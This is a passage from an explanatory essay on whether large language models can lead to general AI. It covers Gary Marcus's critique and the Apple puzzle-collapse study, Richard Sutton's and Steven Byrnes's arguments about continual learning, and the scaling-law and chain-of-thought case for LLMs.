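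The binary example is less damaging to neural networks than it looks, because the network's answers do follow a rule. "Copy the first three digits and write 0" fits the training data as well as "copy all four", though a person would choose the second. The rule a network learns also depends on its design. A Transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text, so it doesn't have to learn copying separately for each digit. Marcus limits the example to certain kinds of network. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he grants that networks now extrapolate somewhat better than in 1998, but he still considers extrapolation the core problem.

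### How missing rules would lead to made-up facts

Marcus thinks an LLM approximates the way people use language, and he told Hoffmann in *‘Not on the Best Path’* that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function". In one of his examples, someone drops clothes off at the dry cleaner's and hasn't picked them up, and GPT-2 puts the clothes "at my mom's house". In another, there are six frogs on a log, two leave and three more join, and GPT-2 gives the total as seventeen. Both times the model produced the right kind of word, a place and a number, but it had not kept track of the clothes or the frogs. An ordinary program would store the location of the clothes in a record and update it when they moved.

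Marcus explains made-up facts in much the same way, arguing that a system without reliable records of individual things fills the gap with something typical. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) reported that Grok 3, from Elon Musk's AI company, produced a confident description of a 5.6-magnitude earthquake in Billings, Montana, that never happened. He says that telling a model not to hallucinate doesn't solve this, because the model can't reliably apply an abstract principle to its own output.

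In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, Marcus also quotes a 2024 study by Apple researchers, which found that changing the names in a problem could alter results by about 10%. A solver that treated "Sophie" as a variable would give the same answer if the name were changed to "Maria". Irrelevant details also changed the answers.

This theory explains the errors about frogs better than it explains the invented earthquakes. A system could handle variables perfectly and still lack information about whether there was an earthquake in Billings. To avoid inventing one, it would have to detect that the information was missing. A simpler explanation is that the next-token loss rewards plausible text whether or not it is true.

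### Why Marcus wants neurosymbolic systems

Marcus wants to keep neural networks but join them with explicit symbols and rules, such as code or formal logic, in neurosymbolic systems. He wants both because neural networks learn well from large amounts of data but abstract poorly, while symbolic programs apply rules reliably but their variables and operations don't explain how a system learns those rules. His 2020 plan also calls for a large store of partly causal knowledge, ways of reasoning over it, and an internal model of the current situation that the system keeps up to date.

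His best examples are systems that already work. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, combined neural networks that judged positions with a conventional search through possible moves, and it played worse without the search. Marcus also counts AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) gave small networks an external memory tool and trained them on short problems. On a task that involved following chains of logical operations through a graph, the networks generalized to graphs of 1,000 nodes, but they generalized less well on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

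These successes, including AlphaGo, are all in areas with clear rules, so Marcus's own objection to Sutton applies to them. When Sutton argued that general methods plus computing power beat built-in human knowledge, Marcus objected that Sutton's evidence came from closed domains such as games, and that common sense is open-ended. Nobody has shown that a hybrid of the kind Marcus describes has common sense either.

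Marcus expects AGI to come, but not from LLMs alone. In December 2025 he said that LLMs give people a chance to think about what a world with AGI would be like, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*. He told Hoffmann that investors' enthusiasm for LLMs leaves "no oxygen" for anything else, which is a version of the detour claim.

### The Apple puzzle study

In June 2025, Apple researchers published a paper that Marcus thought might be a knockout blow. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made harder step by step without changing the rules. The main models were OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and the last two were each compared with a version that did not reason before answering. Each model attempted each size of puzzle 25 times, without tools. A simulator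 checked the list of moves, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

The best-known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, you first move the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, then move the largest, then move the n − 1 smaller ones back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

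M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

According to Marcus in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with seven discs less than 80% of the time and almost never solved it with eight. Seven discs need 127 moves and eight need 255, but the method is the same for any number of discs, so a system that had learned it should be able to solve both.

All the reasoning models eventually fell to near zero on every puzzle, but at very different lengths:

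| Puzzle | Task | Roughly where models collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of discs | 8 discs, 255 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap red and blue checkers along a line | 4 of each colour, 24 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across a river | 3 pairs, 11 moves |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Varied widely between models |

The differences are the study's best evidence for Marcus's theory. A model that can make 100 correct moves in one puzzle and only four in another is probably not limited by length alone. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing solutions are scarcer on the web, so the models were trained on fewer of them. Marcus would predict worse results on less familiar puzzles, but the researchers couldn't inspect the training data to confirm their explanation.

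Two other results surprised the researchers. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving a model the algorithm for Hanoi or Checker Jumping also did not help, even though it then only had to follow instructions.

### Replies to the study

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Lawsen credited Claude with most of the writing. Marcus dismissed the paper as a joke that had got out of hand, and early versions contained mathematical mistakes. But one of its criticisms was right, and the Apple team changed the study because of it.

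That criticism concerned River Crossing. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so the study had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable cases. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases and replied that most models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable. This was a fair answer for the models they had tested. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable cases. It had little trouble with a two-person boat, the case Shojaee and colleagues had relied on in their reply, or with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where there are few ways to get everyone across.

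Lawsen's argument about answer length is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 discs. Eight discs take only some 2,550 tokens, as Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, more or less pointed out. Lawsen's corrected version admits that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that models choose to stop early to avoid a long answer. This may happen sometimes, but Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight discs the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50. A model that makes an illegal move has made a mistake, whatever it thinks about long answers. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at about eight discs. (They tried having two copies of the model work together as well, which was worse. The pair often moved discs back and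 forth indefinitely.)

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would solve Hanoi with 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. Nearly all the answers were correct, though Lawsen ran few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that this is like using software in an exam on integration, since the point was to test reasoning, not to get the answer. Marcus calls the result a "huge win for neurosymbolic AI", because code is symbolic. He also suspects that the models are reproducing programs they have seen, which is likely for such a famous puzzle. But if the result is a win for neurosymbolic AI, an LLM was able to write the symbolic part.

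The reply Marcus takes most seriously is that many people also fail with eight discs. He answers that this is why people invented computers, and that AGI should combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability. This is a reasonable goal, but it sets a higher standard than most definitions of AGI. Even the definition he co-authored with Hendrycks requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult, and most such adults would lose their place during the 255 moves.

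### Did the models lack the rule or lose their place?

Some researchers think the models understood the Tower of Hanoi and failed only in carrying out the solution. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* argues that the models must have known the plan because they followed it correctly for many moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) relabelled the discs at random so that no memorised solution would help, and found a similar collapse. It attributes the collapse to small random errors that accumulate.

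A constant error rate would not produce such a sudden fall. If a model gets all 127 moves right 80% of the time, and errors are independent, it errs on about 0.18% of moves. At that rate it should get all 255 moves right about 64% of the time, rather than almost never. So the error rate must have risen with the number of discs or the length of the answer. Randomness in choosing tokens doesn't seem to be the cause, since DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse at eight discs when Shojaee and colleagues turned that randomness off.

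Calling these errors failures of execution doesn't refute Marcus, because he wants a rule to work every time. But the errors don't prove that a rule is missing either. People who know long multiplication still get some 20-digit products wrong.

*LEAD* found that OpenAI's o4-mini had a low error rate at every step of Hanoi. On Checker Jumping, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 failed more than half the time at a few steps, usually because they miscounted a long row of identical checkers when writing out the new position. One model tended to drop a red checker and the other to add a blue one. Networks still had trouble copying almost 30 years after Marcus's binary experiment. The suggested remedy is to number the checkers. That would probably help, but it would also show how much the result depends on how the problem is written.

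### What later models can do

The 2025 scores are now out of date, and some of the limits have risen considerably. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, models looked up numbers for a list of words and kept a running total. DeepSeek-R1 managed just over 100 steps in one answer, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system split the task into single moves, used several fresh LLM calls for each, and chose the answer by vote.

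Voting fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, as it does on the difficult steps of Checker Jumping. *LEAD* addresses this by having the model predict several moves ahead from different starting points and combining the predictions. On a puzzle with 17 checkers of each colour, which takes 323 moves to solve, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 80% of attempts with this method and in none with voting alone.

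Without such help, collapse is still common. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports it across nine puzzles, though mostly with models from 2025. The most useful recent test is in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026), because it comes close to testing the ability that Marcus says is missing. Prolog is a programming language based on logic. One of its rules might state that p is true of X and Y if q is true of Y and X and s is true of X. To find out whether p is true of two particular objects, a model has to substitute them for X and Y, keep them in the right order, and look up the rules for q and s, which lead to further rules. The researchers varied the depth of these chains from 0 to 22 and asked models whether a statement could be proved, so guessing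 would score 50%.

All eight models were nearly perfect on short chains, but most were close to guessing beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 did well until about depth 12 and was near chance by depth 22. GPT-5.5, the best of the eight, did well until depth 16 and fell to 67% at depth 20. An ordinary Prolog interpreter solves even the largest problems in half a second.

The longer chains came with longer texts, so Al-Negheimish and colleagues ran another test that kept the text the same length. The average accuracy of four open models still fell from about 86% at depth 0 to 68% at depth 10. Some answers were also right for the wrong reason. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly judged 84 statements unprovable, but it correctly named the missing fact in only 34 of those cases.

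These results support a moderate version of Marcus's theory. The models do more than match familiar examples, because they can apply rules to arbitrary symbols, but they don't apply the rules reliably for long. Most of the models could write no more than 64,000 tokens per answer, and the researchers acknowledge that a higher limit might raise the scores. Newer models may also do better, though Marcus can fairly reply that nobody knows in advance where they will fail.

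### The narrow claim and the broad claim

All this is good evidence for the narrow claim. It goes slightly beyond that claim, because the models that collapsed were trained with reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Marcus also argues from Grok 3, which used 15 times the computing power of Grok 2 and still made basic mistakes. This is weaker evidence, because a model can improve a great deal and still make some mistakes.

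The puzzles give little support to the broad claim, because it covers LLMs with tools, and those can write a program for Hanoi or run a Prolog interpreter. (Whether such a system is already neurosymbolic in Marcus's sense is partly a matter of definition.) Marcus also argued in 2025 that models which couldn't solve Hanoi with eight discs had only a remote chance of reaching AGI. That inference is doubtful, because the Riemann proof suggests that LLMs can contribute to very hard intellectual work while remaining poor at long, dull calculations.

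His argument is stronger when no one has stated the problem exactly beforehand. An LLM with a database can keep a permanent record of where the clothes are, but it still has to read the story and decide what to record. If it wrongly enters "mom's house", the database will store that mistake.

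## Sutton's case: LLMs do not learn from their own experience

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has a different complaint from LeCun and Marcus. An LLM learns from records of what people said and did, and stops learning once its makers release it. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sums up Sutton's view: LLMs can't learn on the job however large they get, so AI needs a new architecture, which will make LLMs obsolete. Sutton also denies in the interview that LLMs have goals or can predict what will happen.

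### Predicting people and predicting the world

Sutton wants machines to learn as animals do, by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. An LLM instead trains on text that shows situations and what a person did in them. Sutton concludes that an LLM learns to mimic people, who have a model of the world, without acquiring one itself.

Patel objected that you can ask an LLM what a user is likely to say next and get a sensible prediction. Sutton agreed that it would answer, but said the model wouldn't be surprised or change if the user said something else. Patel pointed out that in next-token training, the model does make a prediction and then adjust. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model itself should say, not what the world does in response.

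This last answer is only partly right. The web is full of conversations, and of programs followed by their output, so a base model often has to predict the response to an action, and training adjusts the model when it predicts wrongly. But other people took those actions, and the adjustment stops when training ends.

Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton invented, makes the idea of surprise precise. The system keeps an estimate V(s) of how well things will turn out from situation s, and corrects it after each step:

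V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the new situation, r is any reward the system got on the way, γ sets the weight given to later rewards, and α sets the size of the correction. The part in square brackets is the surprise. Suppose a chess program rates its chances at 0.5, then takes a rook and rates them at 0.7. No reward comes until the game ends, so with γ = 1 the surprise is 0.2. With α = 0.1, the program raises its estimate for the earlier position to 0.52 and becomes more likely to play such a move again. Sutton thinks the same process can keep a company founder going who hopes for a payoff ten years later, because each sign of progress rewards the steps that led to it. An LLM in use can write that it didn't expect something, but it doesn't learn from the surprise (α = 0).

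### Does an LLM have a goal?

Sutton follows the AI pioneer John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Without a goal, he says, no action is better than another, so normal use provides no way to determine whether a system's output was right. He doesn't count next-token prediction as a goal, because predicting tokens doesn't influence them.

The obvious reply is that reinforcement learning gives LLMs goals. Patel said that models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton conceded that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but said mathematics is different because the consequences of a mathematical step follow from the rules, while those of an action in the world have to be learned. Given that concession, the claim that LLMs have no goals is true of base models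 but false of many current ones. The K2 team, for instance, rewarded its models for what they achieved outside mathematics with search engines and computers, though these are only a small part of the world.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, make a better argument about where rewards come from. They contrast an expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it with a person who eats the cake and reports whether it was good. Only the eater's report depends on how the cake turned out, and they call rewards of this kind grounded. A system that learns from the expert's judgments can't discover a recipe that the expert underrates.

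Their main example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for formal mathematics. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Such checkers are harder to find for most goals. For a user who wants to get fitter, Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that combines heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and adjusts the combination when the user is dissatisfied. This is only a sketch, and the reward would be the same whether the user slept badly because of the system's advice or because of a new baby.

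Developers also choose the goals in advance. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments to teach LLMs to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this approach would be pointless if AI were close to learning as people do. A new analyst can learn a firm's spreadsheets by using them, without a specially built practice environment.

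### Why the author of "The Bitter Lesson" doubts LLMs

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes a pattern that recurred several times in 70 years of AI research. Researchers built human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first and then stopped helping, and general methods that could use more computing power overtook them. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search rather than on an understanding of chess. General methods also overtook programs built on human knowledge in Go, 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. Many people read the essay as an argument for scaling up LLMs.

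Sutton thinks LLMs follow the bitter lesson by turning huge amounts of computation into ability, but break it by relying on human knowledge, of which the internet holds a finite amount. He told Patel that he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake LLMs, which would be another instance of the lesson.

Sutton may be right to extend the lesson this way, but the history in the essay doesn't quite support it. The chess researchers who lost had put their own understanding of the game into their programs by hand, whereas an LLM learns the rules of English from data. The essay itself praises modern speech recognition for learning from huge training sets, which are recordings of people talking. So Sutton has widened the lesson from knowledge that researchers build in to knowledge in data that people produced.

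Patel asked why a system couldn't start as an LLM and then learn from experience. Sutton said nothing prevents this in principle, but in practice researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into that approach and lose to those who don't. His best evidence is AlphaZero, which learned Go without human games and became stronger than AlphaGo, which had learned from them.

Go is a favourable case, though, because two players who move at random still finish the game and one of them wins, so learning can begin at once. Suppose a proof takes 20 correct choices, each from 1,000 options. A system that guesses at random would find it once in 10⁶⁰ attempts, so it would never get a reward to learn from. A pretrained model that makes each choice correctly half the time would find it about once in a million attempts. Estimates of partial progress would help the random guesser, but it would have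 to learn those from some success too. This is why Patel holds, in *Thoughts on Sutton*, that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. AlphaProof, with its 100,000 human proofs, supports this view.

Sutton also denies that children learn much by imitation, because nobody can show a baby which muscles to move. Patel replied that Arctic hunters could never work out for themselves how to find, kill and safely prepare a seal, and have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but called such imitation a small addition to trial and error, and said that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. If AGI means doing office work, though, most of the job depends on what people learn from others.

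Elsewhere Sutton is much milder than when he calls LLMs a dead end. Silver and Sutton write that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a powerful enough foundation. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview with Sutton and his former student, Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, accepts any amount of pretraining but objects to stopping there.

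Both reject the idea that synthetic data can replace experience. Javed asks how a developer would teach a drone to fly by echolocation, like a bat. He says someone would first have to understand the problem well enough to generate the right data. The interviewer replies that newer self-driving companies train mostly in simulation, and Javed answers that engineers had to keep correcting those simulations whenever they failed to match the road. He would rather have the agent build and correct its own simulations.

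### A new employee after six months

The idea behind this is what Sutton and Javed call the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is so much more complex than any mind in it that no training can cover everything, so a system has to learn about the particular part it ends up in. When Patel asked how AI could pick up all that people learn in a new job, Sutton said this hypothesis was the crux.

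After six months of handling claims at a car insurer, a new employee knows which garage inflates its bills and which customers want a phone call instead of a letter. She has also seen a few thousand invoices and can often tell that one is wrong before she can say why.

Suppose the same job goes to an LLM with fixed parameters and a harness that keeps notes. If the work produces 20,000 tokens a day, it will produce 2.5 million in six months, or about 125 working days. The largest K2-Horizon model can take in 512,000 tokens, about five weeks' worth, so the harness has to choose what to include. A note about the dishonest garage will help, perhaps more than the employee's memory would, and a thousand copies of the model can use it the next morning. A note to "be suspicious of odd invoices" is nearly useless. The model can look up old invoices and compare them, but except where the notes help,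 it is no better at judging invoices than it was on its first day.

Writers disagree about how much this matters for AGI. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the model's condition to anterograde amnesia, in which a person can't form new memories. Patel, quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks large companies haven't rebuilt their work around LLMs because this limitation makes it hard to get normal humanlike labour out of them. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* replies that the LLM itself needn't learn continually as long as the whole system does. A footnote in Silver and Sutton's own paper partly supports this view, since it defines reinforcement learning as adapting from experience by any means, including in context. Yet when Sequoia's interviewer mentioned memories and in-context learning, Sutton answered, "Their weights never change."

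He is too strict here, because a system that remembers the garage has learned something. The employee's skill with invoices is a harder case, and notes may never be enough to give a system that skill.

### Can a model learn to learn by imitation?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that an LLM can't pick up continual learning from its training data, even though that data is full of people learning things. His example in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) is a deep Q network, a program that learns to play Atari games by trial and error.

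1. A deep Q network starts with random weights and plays Breakout, changing its weights as it goes and getting steadily better over a million iterations.
2. A transformer watches and trains to predict the network's next move.
3. The developers freeze the transformer's weights and let it play.

The transformer may play about as well as the network it imitates. The real network might keep improving over the next ten million moves, until it played better than anything the transformer had seen, but Byrnes says the transformer would not. The network improved because an update rule changed its weights millions of times. The transformer's weights no longer change, so it would have to simulate all those updates in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while it runs. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could find the network's learning algorithm and run it, but Byrnes thinks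 a transformer will find only the closest approximation it can run with fixed weights.

He makes the same point with the example of Joe, who spends a month studying category theory. An LLM can imitate Joe before or after that month, because people at both stages have written plenty of text. But it can't imitate the learning in between, at least not well enough to continue into a field that nobody has written about.

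Several readers replied that a model can write things down. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which an LLM is trained on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it. The model then gets the best linear algebra textbooks in its context and has to answer hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that it would fail, because eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices, and a transformer has only a fixed number of layers in which to build one idea on another. Byrnes argues that writing notes wouldn't help, since the model starts again from the same weights after each token and would understand its notes no better than the textbooks. A student could learn the subject from the same books over several months because her brain would change as she read.

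The best reply is that writing removes the limit on depth. A model with 100 layers can carry out about 100 steps in sequence for one token, but up to 100,000 over 1,000 tokens, as long as each token passes on what the next step needs. Reinforcement learning could also reward a model for writing explanations it can absorb quickly. The reader who made this argument accepted that current models are bad at this and would fail the linear algebra test. Byrnes thinks no explanation could be good enough.

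It isn't obvious that he is right. The Prolog test suggests that models can build on rules they have only just met, though not for very long. But following a rule is easier than coming up with a useful new concept. Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes wrote, but it would be a much better test than anything either side has offered.

Another reader worried that the argument would have "proved" ten years ago that no transformer could do eight hours of programming in an unfamiliar codebase, since a person learns while doing that. Byrnes replied that the models can do such tasks without learning anything new, as could anyone who had read two billion lines of code, which would take a century of reading day and night. This may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because one can explain almost any success by saying that the model already knew enough.

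### Tests of imitated learning

For the Atari case, Byrnes proposes stopping the recording while the teacher is still improving and seeing whether the imitator goes on to beat the teacher. One reader thought an existing study had shown something similar, because its imitator improved much faster than the teacher. But the graph showed only 31 episodes of the teacher's play, and the imitator had probably trained on a longer run, in which the teacher got better. The reader conceded the point. Byrnes compares the imitator's faster improvement to beating a video game boss in two attempts after watching a friend take 20, which shows that you have learned how to beat the boss and is different from learning how to learn.

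A small experiment that another reader posted in 2026 went the other way. The problem was a multi-armed bandit, which is like a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. A standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound) always plays the machine with the highest value of

x̄ᵢ + √(2 ln t / nᵢ)

where x̄ᵢ is the average payout of machine i so far, nᵢ is how often the player has tried it, and t is the total number of plays. The second term favours machines that the player has hardly tried. After 50 plays, a machine with an average of 0.6 from 40 tries scores about 1.04, and one with an average of 0.5 from ten tries scores about 1.38, so UCB plays the second. The reader trained a small recurrent network to imitate UCB over 50 plays. The finished network, with its weights fixed, went on learning successfully up to the 100th play.

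So imitation can pass on a way of learning, and the title of Byrnes's post is too strong if taken literally. But with ten machines, everything UCB has learned fits into 20 numbers, an average and a count for each machine, which a recurrent network can easily keep track of. A deep Q network stores what it has learned in a vast number of weights, and a person who has spent 20 years in a profession has presumably changed far more than that. Byrnes allows that a network with a large enough memory could imitate such learning in principle, but he doubts that training would ever produce a network that does.

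Byrnes's conclusion is also narrower than Sutton's. He says the post doesn't mean LLMs can't scale to superintelligence, and he doesn't address how far imitation explains today's models, which have also had reinforcement learning. He expects someone will invent real continual learning, in the form of code that changes the weights.

### Changing the weights

Developers can already do this, but new lessons damage old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a tiny model with two weights might predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has learned that the input (1, 0) should give 2, and its weights are 2 and 0. It must now learn that (1, 1) should give 6. Its current answer, 2, is 4 too low. Ordinary training splits the correction equally between the weights, which become 4 and 2. The new answer is right, but (1, 0) now gives 4 instead of 2.

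Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the problem is "totally curable". Part of his cure is to give every weight its own step size. In the example, if the first weight is fixed and the second can change, the weights become 2 and 4, and both answers are right. The network would have to learn which weights to protect. The other part is an algorithm called continual backprop, which keeps adding new units with random weights so that the network always has fresh units to learn with. Javed says developers couldn't add all this to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch. But he said "absolutely" when the interviewer asked whether the algorithms could work for LLMs, which is hard to reconcile with the broad claim. Sutton hopes to have the combination working in the next couple of years.

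Some companies get around forgetting by averaging over many users. Javed grants that the programming tool Cursor updates its models' weights from what users do, and he counts this as continual learning. Cursor makes each update from a large batch of many people's data, so no single example can do much damage. For the same reason, no single user can teach the model much, and the insurer's lesson about the dishonest garage would have almost no effect.

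Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana AI published in February 2026, works on a single document. A second network reads the document and produces a change to the LLM's weights at once, without the usual run of fine-tuning. To keep the change small, it uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which builds the change to a large table of weights from two thin ones:

ΔW = BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the change takes only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. A commenter on Byrnes's post cited Doc-to-LoRA and thought such results made any inherent disadvantage of LLMs very questionable. Byrnes called the ideas cool but said they aren't real continual learning, by which he means new ways of thinking that build on one another, rather than new information. Another reader asked whether much larger adapters might be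 enough, perhaps as large as the model itself. The linear algebra test would help here too, if the second network read the textbooks and the LLM then had to answer without them.

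## The case that LLMs can lead to general AI

People who expect LLMs to lead to AGI argue that predicting text can teach a network much more than how people write, and that larger models and reinforcement learning keep adding abilities. They can accept that today's models learn little on the job and lose track of what they are doing in long tasks. If something essential is still missing, LLMs may soon be good enough at AI research to help find it. No other method has so far produced anything as broadly capable.

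### What predicting text can teach

Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, defended LLMs against LeCun in Pioneer Works' public debate *Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds*. According to The Decoder, Brown compared next-token prediction to evolution. Evolution favours whatever leaves more offspring, and over time this simple rule has produced eyes, wings and brains. LLM training follows an equally simple rule, which is only to reduce prediction error, but a network may have to develop complicated abilities to predict well.

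The comparison with evolution is a good answer to the claim that an LLM can't reason because it only predicts the next word. Next-word prediction is the training task, and a network can learn to do it in many ways, some of which may involve reasoning. The comparison gives less reason to expect general intelligence, because evolution has produced millions of species and only one of them does algebra.

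The skill of the people who wrote the text also doesn't limit what a model can learn from it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an example in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Suppose a web page lists 8,633 and then its prime factors, 89 and 97. The writer only had to multiply two primes, but a model that reads from left to right gets the product first and has to find the factors, which is harder. A perfect predictor would therefore have abilities that the writer lacked. Real training may never produce such abilities, because a model can usually reduce its loss more easily by learning something else.

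Brown's evidence was that models can solve Math Olympiad problems that weren't in their training data, and that researchers have found internal "circuits" for mathematics that nobody programmed. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes one such circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the sum while another computes its last digit, 5, from 6 plus 9. Together they give 95. This is calculation, and the model learned it from training on text. But it isn't the method children learn at school, and Marcus could fairly say that half of it is an approximation.

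LeCun accepted in the debate that LLMs are useful and have superhuman knowledge in text form, but he objected that the same approach fails in the physical world. Brown's evidence came from mathematics and LeCun's from robots that can't clear a table, so each could be right about his own examples.

### What the scaling laws predict

Brown sees no sign that LLMs are reaching a limit, and expects them to keep improving with more data and computing power. The main support for this view is a formula that relates a model's loss to its size and its training data:

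L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here L is the average loss per token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because some text is unpredictable, such as the name that follows "My sister is called". The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little data. Researchers find E, A, B, a and b by training many models of different sizes and fitting the formula to the results.

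In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a DeepMind team estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later reanalyzed the work and got different values, but the original ones show how the formula works. The table compares a model about the size of the DeepMind team's own with one that has ten times the parameters and ten times the data.

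| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable loss, E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from too few parameters | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Loss from too little data | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Total loss, L | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Typical probability of the right token | 14% | 16% |

The computation needed for training grows with N times D, so training the second model takes about 100 times as much. This roughly halves the avoidable part of the loss. The loss would keep falling this way, but each further halving would take another hundredfold increase in computation, and even a perfect model would give the right token a typical probability of only about 18%.

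The formula made large training runs less risky by letting a company forecast the loss before paying for the computers. But it didn't forecast what the model would be able to do, because the loss can be almost the same whether or not a model gains an important ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a difficult inference, and a model learns to make it, so that the probability it gives to the right token rises from 0.01 to 0.9. The loss on that token falls by 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.00045, less than half a percent of the improvement in the table.

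The formula also applies only to text like the training data, so it doesn't resolve Marcus's worry about unfamiliar cases. It has no term for learning after training, which Sutton thinks matters most. The data may also run out. LeCun said in the debate that a model might train on about 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read, and the web has a limited amount of text. The scaling laws alone don't refute the narrow claim.

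### What written reasoning and reinforcement learning add

Defenders of LLMs now rarely rely on pretraining alone. They expect more from models that write out their reasoning, and the theory of computation partly explains why.

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and you get a long list of swaps, such as "swap cups 2 and 5". You can find out where the ball ends up by following it through the list one swap at a time. A transformer that has to answer immediately has only its layers to work with, and under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no such transformer can solve the puzzle for lists of every length. If a transformer writes down the ball's position after each swap, the puzzle becomes easy, because each new position depends only on the previous one and the next swap.

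William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a general version of this in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024). A transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems that a computer could split into many small calculations and do in parallel. If the number of steps can grow in proportion to the length of the input, n, a transformer can do anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, including tracking the ball. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, transformers can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

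This proof refutes the argument that the transformer design itself rules out long chains of reasoning, but it shows only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them, and the models that scored close to chance on long Prolog problems evidently didn't have them. The proof also doesn't refute Byrnes's argument about continual learning, because his doubts are about what training will find.

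Reinforcement learning makes training more likely to find useful weights. It rewards results instead of a match with human text, so the model can discover methods that no one has written down, and E is no obstacle. The effect shows up in Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best scores have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify, because programming and mathematics are natural targets for reinforcement learning.

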